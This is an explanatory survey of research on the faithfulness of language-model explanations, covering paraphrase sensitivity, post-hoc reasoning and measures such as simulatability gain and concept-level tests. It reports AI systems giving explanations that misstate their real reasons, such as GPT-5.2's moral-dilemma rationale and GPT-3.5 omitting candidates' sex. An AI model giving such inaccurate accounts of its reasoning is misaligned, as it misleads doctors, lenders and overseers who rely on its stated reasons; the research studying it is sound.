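# Faithfulness of language-model explanations under paraphrase

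## What makes an explanation faithful, and what can rewording change?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. When asked whether a loan applicant is likely to default, or whether a patient probably has heart disease, it gives an answer and reasons in ordinary prose. People read the reasons to decide how much to rely on the answer. But the program generates both, and nothing guarantees that the reasons describe what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the answer.

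A paraphrase is a rewording that aims to keep the meaning. Users phrase the same question in many ways, and a clinic or a bank might use a second model to put an explanation into plainer language. Whether a paraphrased explanation matches the original text is separate from whether it matches the model's decision process, and it can do either one without the other.

### Faithful, convincing, correct, fluent

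*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and later work repeatedly returns to this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. As a warning, the paper describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that may have played no part in the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more precisely, as convincingness regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

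An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they accept more right answers and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

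Answer accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, regardless of the explanations given with them. The computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, whose definition is quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), cautions against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the answer. A model can reach the right diagnosis by a crude shortcut and then give a textbook-quality argument for it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct answers at all, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones.

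Among real models, one can answer more accurately than another without reasoning more faithfully. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label over a thousand pieces of model reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 75.3%, yet the experts judged 26.0% of Qwen's reasoning unfaithful, compared with 22.0% of Llama's. The gap in faithfulness is small, and both are small models from 2024.

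Fluency is how smoothly and grammatically a text reads, regardless of what it says. "This patient is at high risk because her surname begins with M" is fluent but would convince nobody. Fluency also guarantees little about what a reader learns. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that a smooth rewrite of the evidence behind a model's answer was less helpful to an observer predicting the model's other answers than a stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence.

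Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it always leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and they prefer to ask whether one is faithful enough for its purpose on a given task or kind of input. Even this is hard to determine, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers rely on indirect tests instead, each with its own assumptions.

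### Reasons that come before the answer, and reasons that come after

A self-explanation is a model's written account of why it gave an answer. In the simplest arrangement, the model answers first, then generates an explanation from the question and answer. In a chain of thought, the model writes reasoning text first, then generates its answer from the question and that text.

A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model writes it before answering. An explanation written afterwards cannot, though it may still describe accurately how the model reached the answer.

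However, writing the reasoning first does not make it faithful. Shen and colleagues use the term "post-hoc reasoning" for chains of thought whose steps justify an answer settled in advance. They classify about 42% of the unfaithful chains in their collection this way. In nearly all the rest, the steps look coherent but lack a real causal connection to the question or to the answer.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report an unfaithful self-explanation from GPT-5.2 that looks reasonable. In a moral dilemma about a car, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The principle is defensible as moral philosophy, but it doesn't explain the model's choices,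 since a model that followed it would have driven straight on both times.

### An invented patient

In an invented example, a language model reads the record of a 74-year-old with mildly raised cholesterol and rates the patient's risk of heart disease as high. Suppose we know the model's decision process fully, which is never possible in practice, and the rating depends almost entirely on age. Changing the age to 45 reduces the rating to low, while changing the cholesterol to normal leaves it high.

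The model gives a faithful explanation: "The rating is high almost entirely because of the patient's age. Cholesterol may matter slightly." A second model rewrites it for a letter as "The patient's age and cholesterol put them at risk."

The letter reads as well as the original, arguably better. But if the patient's cholesterol came down, someone who had read the original would correctly expect little or no change in the rating, while someone who had read the letter would reasonably expect the rating to fall. Mayne and colleagues base their approach on this kind of prediction. They reason that a faithful explanation should make readers better at guessing the model's answers to similar cases, such as two heart patients whose records differ only in age. By that standard the letter is worse than no explanation, at least for anyone interested in cholesterol.

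In the letter, the rewrite drops "almost entirely" and "slightly", so it no longer shows that one cause is dominant and the other marginal. This loss is easy to overlook because the rewrite adds no new factor and gets both factors' directions right. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that checks prose explanations for errors in a factor's rank of importance, as well as in its value and direction.

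The rewrite also drops "may". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion, meaning a change in how confidently a text expresses a claim when the rewriting was supposed to preserve the meaning. In a real example they give, a radiology report mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but a language model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

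The invented letter also shifts the explanation from what produced the rating to what endangers the patient. Cholesterol is a risk factor for heart disease, so a medically informed reader may well find the letter more convincing than the original, even though it is less faithful.

Source fidelity is how well a reworded text keeps the content and degree of certainty of the original. The letter has poor source fidelity. Belem and colleagues use the term "epistemic faithfulness" when they ask rewriters to preserve certainty as well as content, but they mean faithfulness to a text, not to a model's decision process.

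### Four combinations

Suppose later tests show whether the patient has heart disease, and the rating counts as right if the patient has it. The test result doesn't affect how the model reached its rating, so either text can come with a right or wrong answer. Shen and colleagues found all four combinations in real chains of thought, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) also reports them in a later analysis of the released data.

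| Combination | The invented patient | Count: Shen and colleagues | Count: Angdembay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful explanation | Has heart disease; the text gives age as nearly the whole reason | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful explanation | Has heart disease; the text gives age and cholesterol as equals | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong answer, faithful explanation | No heart disease; the text gives age as nearly the whole reason | 189 | 281 |
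| Wrong answer, unfaithful explanation | No heart disease; the text gives age and cholesterol as equals | 204 | 233 |

A wrong answer with a faithful explanation is still useful, because the clinic can learn from it that the model relies too heavily on age and act on that. With the unfaithful explanation, anyone looking for the source of the mistake would waste time on cholesterol. A right answer with an unfaithful explanation is probably the hardest case to notice, since nothing has gone wrong yet, but it can mislead a doctor who uses the explanation to predict how the model will assess the next patient.

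In both sets of counts, close to half of the cases fall outside the top row. (Shen and colleagues write "nearly 40%", but their figures add up to 49%.) Both sources have about 790 right answers, but the original paper reports unfaithful reasoning in 23% of them and the later analysis in 14%. Angdembay and colleagues also found that the codes for right and wrong answers were swapped in the documentation of the released data. They worked out the true meaning by comparing the codes with the stored answers, among other checks, and the maintainers have since corrected the documentation. Because the error was in the documentation and not the labels, it does not obviously explain the difference in counts.

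More fundamentally, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Shen and colleagues' two annotators did judge by reading, looking for visible signs such as skipped steps. They agreed closely, but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not resolve. Their agreement shows that two people can apply the same criteria in the same way, but not that the criteria identify unfaithful reasoning. The counts are best read as showing that every combination is common, with the exact proportions uncertain.

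### What changes when the wording changes

Rewording the question, changing its context and rewording the explanation have different effects because only some of these changes make the model answer again.

Rewording a question can change how a model reaches its answer, so a changed explanation does not prove unfaithfulness. If a doctor asks "How worried should a cardiologist be about this patient?" instead of "Is this patient at high risk?", the model runs again and may give a different rating, or the same rating for different reasons. If its decision process has changed, a faithful explanation should change too.

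The model also runs afresh when the surrounding context changes, even if the question and the record stay the same. For example, adding a note in which a colleague blames cholesterol might affect the rating, the explanation or both. If it affects only the explanation, the model now cites cholesterol as the reason for a rating that still depends on age.

Rewording a finished explanation doesn't change the rating or whatever produced it, so any gain or loss of faithfulness comes from the text alone. Chains of thought are a partial exception. If someone rewords one and feeds it back before the model has answered, the model generates its answer with the new text in its context, and the answer may change.

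A paraphrase of the question is supposed to leave its facts unchanged. Changing a patient's age from 74 to 45 instead produces a counterfactual, a version of the input with one or more features changed. Researchers use counterfactuals to see whether the answer changes.

A model is consistent when its outputs agree on inputs that mean the same, or nearly the same. Its explanations can be consistent without being faithful. For example, a model could cite cholesterol in answer to every version of the doctor's question while basing every rating on age. The field's terminology can blur this distinction. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the definitions in use. They separate faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, from robustness, which concerns how much an explanation changes when the input changes. They also found that some papers use "fidelity"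 for robustness.

### Two ways for a rewrite to fail

The invented letter misleads the reader because it distorts a faithful explanation. An accurate paraphrase can also mislead if the original explanation is unfaithful. Suppose the model's explanation of its rating had given age and cholesterol equal weight. The same letter would then have excellent source fidelity but mislead the reader just as badly.

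Both problems can occur in one system. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system in which a small language model turns numerical scores into a short written rationale. The scores come from SHAP and LIME, two standard methods for estimating how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and the system put the probability of default at 94%. According to the scores, the size of the loan was by far the largest reason. The rationale omitted it and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and purpose for borrowing, all of which lowered the risk according to the scores. The prompt had listed its main factors with their correct directions, so the language model introduced the distortion.

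The scores were also unreliable. SHAP and LIME largely agreed on which inputs mattered across applicants but disagreed about their order, so even a write-up that matched the scores perfectly might have ranked the reasons wrongly. Pratama and Tseng note that one audited case doesn't establish a failure rate, and the model that wrote the explanation had only 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They suspect that the model's prior associations about credit overrode the scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o-mini, which listed the status of an applicant's checking account first among the reasons, regardless of its actual rank.

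Pratama and Tseng also remark that a narrative cannot be more faithful than the scores it summarises. That seems right as a practical rule, though a careless rewrite can make an explanation more faithful by luck. If the model's explanation had wrongly given age and cholesterol equal weight, a rewriter who dropped cholesterol to save space would have brought the text closer to the truth about the rating. The practical difficulty is the accurate paraphrase of an unfaithful explanation. Comparing a rewrite with its source can expose the distorted letter, but it cannot reveal a fault that the rewrite copied from the source.

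## Do models express the same knowledge consistently across wordings and contexts?

A doctor who asks a model the same question in two ways may get two different answers. Researchers mostly study this with questions that have a known correct answer, so they can tell when a rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one. The results also matter for explanations, because a rewording that changes the answer may also change the reasons behind it.

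Inconsistency across wordings predates today's chatbots. In 2019, Gan and Ng found that question-answering systems were much less accurate on paraphrased versions of questions from a standard reading test. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a collection of factual queries each worded several ways, and found that language models of the time often changed their answers when a query was reworded.

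Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 newer models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. Scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, though the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable. A benchmark can therefore show which of two models is better while overstating how well either would answer questions in users' own words.

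### Stable averages, unstable answers

An overall score can hide many changes in individual answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, examined individual answers from 13 models, from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1. They used factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

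The team had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, each time with a hint to change either the structure (e.g. by reordering clauses) or the tone (e.g. to formal or casual). They discarded any paraphrase with 80% or more word overlap with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions asked for the same information, and a separate model checked that each version implied the other. Five human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

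A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to identically worded questions. Faghih and colleagues removed this randomness by using deterministic decoding, so they could attribute any change in a model's answer to the wording.

Rewording the questions mostly changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers changed far more. For the least consistent pairing of model and benchmark, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings on just over 23% of questions. The share of paraphrase sets with conflicting results reached just over 47%.

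The factual benchmarks had three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" also counts as a change. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.0% on SimpleQA with both the original wordings and the paraphrases, but its grade still changed on 9% of the questions.

Stronger models were more consistent. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's grade for the original wording differed from its most common grade on 3% of questions, and 15% of its paraphrase sets contained a conflict. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and a long chain of thought also helped, but neither eliminated the inconsistency.

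Faghih and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed the published wording of a question but got a new paraphrase right. Having seen the published wordings in training could explain why models get some questions wrong only after they are paraphrased, but it would not explain these cases.

### Right at least once, right every time

Suppose question *i* has *k<sub>i</sub>* wordings and the model gets *c<sub>i</sub>* of them right. Average accuracy is the mean of *c<sub>i</sub>* / *k<sub>i</sub>* across questions. Two further measures put bounds on what the model can do. At-least-one accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording (*c<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 1), and all-wordings accuracy is the share it gets right in every wording (*c<sub>i</sub>* = *k<sub>i</sub>*).

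Here is an invented example with four questions in five wordings each.

| Question | Wordings answered correctly | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 of 5 | Yes | No |
| C | 2 of 5 | Yes | No |
| D | 0 of 5 | No | No |
| **Accuracy** | **55% (11 of 20)** | **75% (3 of 4)** | **25% (1 of 4)** |

The example can also show how results can change between wordings without changing the score. Suppose the model got question B wrong only in its original wording, and the original wording of question C is one of the two that it got right. The model then scores 50% on the original wordings, with A and C right, and 50% by majority vote, with A and B right, but its result differs on half of the questions. Similarly, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA by both methods, although its grade changed on 23% of the questions.

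In the real results, accuracy on the original wordings was close to average accuracy across wordings. The share of questions a model got right in at least one wording was higher, and the share it got right in every wording was lower. In some cases, a model got a further 30% of the questions right in at least one paraphrase. The gap tended to be widest for models with middling accuracy.

Both measures depend on how many wordings the researchers try. Adding wordings can only raise at-least-one accuracy and lower all-wordings accuracy. A model that gets each wording right 95% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, would get all twenty wordings right on only 36% of questions. A model can therefore have a very low all-wordings score even if it rarely makes mistakes on any single wording, and studies that use different numbers of wordings can't be compared directly on either measure.

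### Which changes do the most damage?

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with an average of about 20 variations per problem. The problems came from GSM8K and one other set of mathematics problems, and from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

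Some of the variations placed a problem in a new context. For example, a sum about the thickness of four books became a question about a display in an artist's studio. The numbers stayed the same, but the new contexts turned more correct answers into wrong ones than replacing the names of things in the problem did. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did the most harm, turning 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. Recasting a problem as a short program did the same to 41.2%, but it also corrected 21.6% of wrong answers, more than any other change. The same changes tended to do the most harm in every model.

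These studies offer little evidence on two other changes of context, a different language and an earlier conversation. Faghih and colleagues left other languages to future work, and Lunardi and colleagues excluded benchmarks that depend on earlier dialogue.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. In their results, strong models lose many more correct answers to rewording than they gain, whereas for weak models the two numbers are closer or the gains are larger. But a model that starts at 95% can lose far more answers than it can gain. The pattern on GSM8K reverses when losses are measured as a share of the answers each model first got right. GPT-OSS-20B failed at least one variation of 60% of the problems it had first answered correctly, while the much weaker Mistral-7B did so for 94%. Read this way, the results agree with the finding by Faghih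 and colleagues that stronger models are steadier.

Rewording a problem is less likely to make a model's correct answer incorrect when the model is confident, but it still sometimes does. Thakur and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the words it generated in response to the original problem. After rewording, 38.1% of the correct answers in the low-confidence group became incorrect, compared with 18.5% in the high-confidence group. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is rough. It averages over everything the model writes, including its reasoning, so a model can assign high probabilities to routine phrases while being very uncertain about the final number.

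### A change of preference inside the model

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions in ways that keep their meaning but lead another model to a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase led it to a wrong answer 6.2% of the time, and at least one of five did so 14.6% of the time. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 48.0% and 87.0%. Ordinary rewordings would probably cause fewer errors, since the paraphrasing model was rewarded for causing them. The paraphrases that caused errors were not noticeably longer or more complex than those that didn't.

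The researchers then examined how some of these failures develop inside Qwen2.5-3B. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its answer comes out of the last one. At each layer, the team converted the model's intermediate state into probabilities for the next word. They compared the first word, or piece of a word, of the correct answer with the first piece of the wrong answer that the paraphrase had produced:

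preference = log *p*(correct) − log *p*(wrong)

A positive value means that the layer favours the correct answer. In one case, where the correct answer was "Greek", the results for the original question and its paraphrases differed little in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the preference for "Greek" grew stronger with the original question, but shifted towards "film" with one paraphrase and "English" with another.

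The model produced the wrong word in these cases, so the last layer had to favour it. The analysis adds that the split appeared late, which suggests that the paraphrase didn't simply garble the question from the start. Yu and colleagues show only a few such cases and present them as diagnostic evidence, without claiming to have found the cause. Still, the cases fit the idea that a new wording can change how a model arrives at an answer.

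### Similar text, conflicting answers

Other evidence suggests that wording sometimes makes very little difference. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. In the main comparison, they had 25 models respond 50 times each to 100 prompts. They measured how similar the responses were using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. When one model responded repeatedly to one prompt, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses.

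Paraphrasing the prompt did not always make responses more varied. When Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B were given five versions of a request for a metaphor about time, with verbs such as "write", "compose" and "generate", both compared time to a river all five times. Several other models were given different versions of a request for a paragraph on the internet and society, and they kept writing that the internet had "profoundly" changed society. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate repetition, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

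Models can repeat themselves in this way and still give the conflicting answers found in the other studies, because a similarity score doesn't measure correctness. "The treaty was signed in 1848" and "The treaty was signed in 1849" are almost the same sentence, but at most one is right. Conversely, "twelve" and "a dozen" look different but give the same answer.

Consistency also depends on the kind of question. An open-ended prompt has many acceptable responses, so a model can give its most probable one every time without being wrong. A factual answer may depend on a single word. If two candidates for that word are almost equally probable, a small change in the question can change which one the model chooses and leave the rest of the sentence the same. An explanation can change in the same way. "The rating is high because of the patient's age" and "The rating is high because of the patient's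 cholesterol" differ by one word but describe different decision processes.

### What does one right answer show?

Faghih and colleagues argue that a model that gets a question right in one wording and wrong in four others knows the answer but retrieves it unreliably. They reason that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to produce the answer in its own words. Someone guessing the capital of France, for example, would have thousands of cities to choose from.

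A guess can also draw on partial knowledge. Suppose training has narrowed a model's answer for the date of an event to five possible years, including the right one, and the model effectively picks one at random for each new wording. Over eight wordings, it would have an 83% chance of giving the right year at least once. That right answer would reflect some relevant knowledge, but less than knowing the date.

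Luck matters far more in multiple-choice tests. A model guessing at random among four options would answer correctly at least once in twenty attempts 99.7% of the time. Thakur and colleagues report that models answered 90% to 97% of MMLU questions correctly at least once, which is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to use the supposed hidden knowledge. They had seven models write several paraphrases of each question in a subset of SimpleQA before answering it. The share of correct answers rose in six of the models, but so did the share of wrong answers. The table shows both percentages for four of the models, before and after the change.

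| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |

GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5-turbo mostly just answered more often, giving about nine extra wrong answers for every extra correct one. GPT-4o answered less often. If the paraphrases had mainly helped the models retrieve facts they already had, we would expect more results like GPT-4.1's.

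Imperfect paraphrases may also explain the inconsistency. On GSM8K, the human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of pairs. If that share of the paraphrases were flawed at random, a question with eight paraphrases would have a 47% chance of including at least one bad one. A single bad paraphrase can lower all-wordings accuracy or create a conflict within a set, but it is much less likely to change the majority grade.

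To see how much flawed paraphrases affected the results, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which the original grade differed from the majority grade fell by half for GPT-4.1-mini, from 2.7% to 1.35%, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. Flawed paraphrases may therefore explain much of the small inconsistency in strong models on GSM8K, but little of the larger inconsistency in weak ones.

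The worry is greater for *The Wording Effect*, because Thakur and colleagues didn't have people check their variations. Their opening example is the problem about the four books, which gives the thickness of the first two and the information needed to work out the others. Phi-4 failed the version made up of smaller questions, replying that it didn't have enough information. The paper prints only part of that version, and that part contains none of the measurements. If the rest left them out too, Phi-4 was right. Rewriting problems as smaller questions also had the highest failure rate overall of any type of change. Other changes on their list, such as "content removal" and "added ambiguity", could easily alter a problem as well.

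When different models wrote, checked and graded the variations, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong in at least one variation fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The ranking of the tested models from most to least fragile hardly changed.

Bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, though. Adding blank space to a problem, which shouldn't change its meaning, still eliminated 11.7% of the correct answers. Models therefore seem to have some real sensitivity to the form of a question, but its exact size is uncertain. A correct answer to one wording shows that the model can produce it, but correct answers across many carefully checked wordings are much better evidence that a user who phrases the question differently will get it too.

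## How is faithfulness measured apart from answer accuracy?

Researchers can measure a model's answer accuracy by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Faithfulness is harder to measure because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, nobody has a set of true explanations to compare the model's explanations with. Language models are also so large, and often so closely guarded by their developers, that older methods of tracing a prediction back to the input are nearly impossible to apply.

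Even full access to a model's internals doesn't yet solve the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that make a model's internal activity readable. A second model read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on the predictions it made from the transcript alone.

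Researchers use proxies to measure faithfulness. They change something and compare the model's response with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, Gemma-3-27B repeatedly gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min). Its responses described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. With the names changed to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30. This result supports the explanation but doesn't show how the model processed the names.

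| Test | What researchers change | What they observe | Sign of unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | The input, and whether an observer has read the explanation | How often the observer predicts the model's new answer | The explanation doesn't help, or makes predictions worse |
| Concept changes | One concept in the input, such as a candidate's sex | How far the answers shift, and how often explanations cite the concept | Explanations omit influential concepts or cite unimportant ones |
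| Necessity and sufficiency | The cited evidence, or everything except the cited evidence | Whether the answer stays the same | The answer survives without the cited evidence, or changes when only that evidence remains |
| Invented inputs | The whole input, while the explanation still fits | Whether the answer stays the same | Inputs that fit the explanation get different answers |
| Hints | A clue to one answer, added to the prompt | Whether the model switches to that answer and mentions the clue | The clue changes the answer but the explanation omits it |
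| Planted reasoning | The model's own chain of thought | Whether the answer follows the planted text, and what reason the model gives afterwards | The model follows the text but gives a different reason |

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues base their measure on simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to similar inputs. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives the question, the answer and a counterfactual, such as another heart patient with a slightly different record. It predicts the first model's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the counterfactual, which shows whether the predictions were right.

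If *A*<sub>without</sub> and *A*<sub>with</sub> are the shares of correct predictions in the two conditions, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is:

NSG = (*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%, because it removes the same share of the remaining errors. An NSG of 100% means that explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they lower the predictor's accuracy.

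A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose the model wrongly rates a healthy 74-year-old as high risk and explains that the rating depends almost entirely on age. If the predictor then expects a high rating for a healthy 76-year-old, and the model gives one, the explanation gets credit. The predictor sees the original answer both with and without the explanation, so an explanation gets no credit for repeating it.

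Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions with two possible answers each, drawn from seven datasets on subjects such as diagnosis, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, a pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the medically implausible patients that random edits can produce. The records need to be similar because an explanation of one answer may not apply to a very different question. For example, a model's explanation of why a hummingbird weighs more than a pea can't be used to predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

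Averaged over five predictors, explanations improved predictions for every model. The gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised (NSG). For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to just over 82%, an NSG of 34.7%. The lowest and highest NSGs both came from small models, Qwen3-0.6B (11.0%) and Gemma 3 4B (36.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 had an NSG of 28.4%.

The average NSG varied widely by subject, with 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of −30.4%, so the predictors would have done better without them.

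The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the model's next answer wrong after reading it. The share of such explanations ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Qwen3-0.6B. One example was GPT-5.2's explanation in the car dilemma, which the model's own choice contradicted when the sexes were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a wrong prediction rather than caused it.

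Random variation in the model's answers also limits the score, since nobody can reliably predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation by having two models answer the questions repeatedly. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

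### Does the gain come from self-knowledge?

An explanation could help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, a sensible account of heart disease might help someone guess what any competent model would say. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

In all five families, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time in the job, while Claude cited several factors, including low pay and a junior position. When the employee had more education and had stayed longer, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got the new answer right when they saw the model's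 own explanation and wrong when they saw the other model's.

On average, though, the borrowed explanations did nearly as well. In the GPT-5 family, they produced an NSG of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own. Across the five families, a different model's explanations provided roughly 90% of the gain that a model's own did. Only a small part of the gain is therefore evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. The explanations could still be faithful, because models trained on similar text may reach their answers in similar ways.

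Some of the benefit may also come from making predictors less likely to expect a change when the answer stays the same. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. An explanation could reduce these mistakes by making the original answer seem well founded, whether or not it gave the real reasons. The stronger predictors made fewer of these mistakes without explanations, and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

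The researchers also varied the prompt, asking Qwen3-32B to act as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, and made similar changes for two other subjects. The NSG was 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, with no significant difference. This suggests that the overall score doesn't depend on a particular phrasing, at least for this model. As with answer accuracy, however, individual explanations could get better or worse from one wording to the next even if the average is stable.

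### Changing one concept at a time

NSG shows that an explanation misleads, but not which part is misleading. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that can identify that part by comparing the concepts that influence a model's answers with the concepts its explanations cite.

In one study's opening example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates for a nursing job was better qualified, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills, but never sex.

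The measure has two parts for each concept *C* in a question *x*. The causal effect is how far the model's answers shift when the value of the concept changes:

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over alternative values *c*′ of *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*(answer | *x* with *c*′) ‖ *P*(answer | *x*))

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if changing the concept leaves the answers exactly as they were. The explanation-implied effect is how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason:

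EE(*x*, *C*) = average over all values *c* of *P*(explanation cites *C* | *x* with *c*)

The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation, across its concepts, between how much each concept matters to the model's answer and how often the model's explanations cite it. The score is high when the model mostly cites the concepts that matter, whether or not its answer is correct.

A second language model lists the concepts in a question, rewrites the question with different values for those concepts, and judges which concepts each explanation cites. A question may contain only a few concepts, which makes a separate correlation for each question unreliable. With just two concepts, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, unless the two have equal effects or equal citation rates. Matton and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that shares information across the whole dataset.

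In a test of social bias using this method, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence had affected their answers. These models are now old, so the findings are better evidence of what the method can detect than of how current systems behave.

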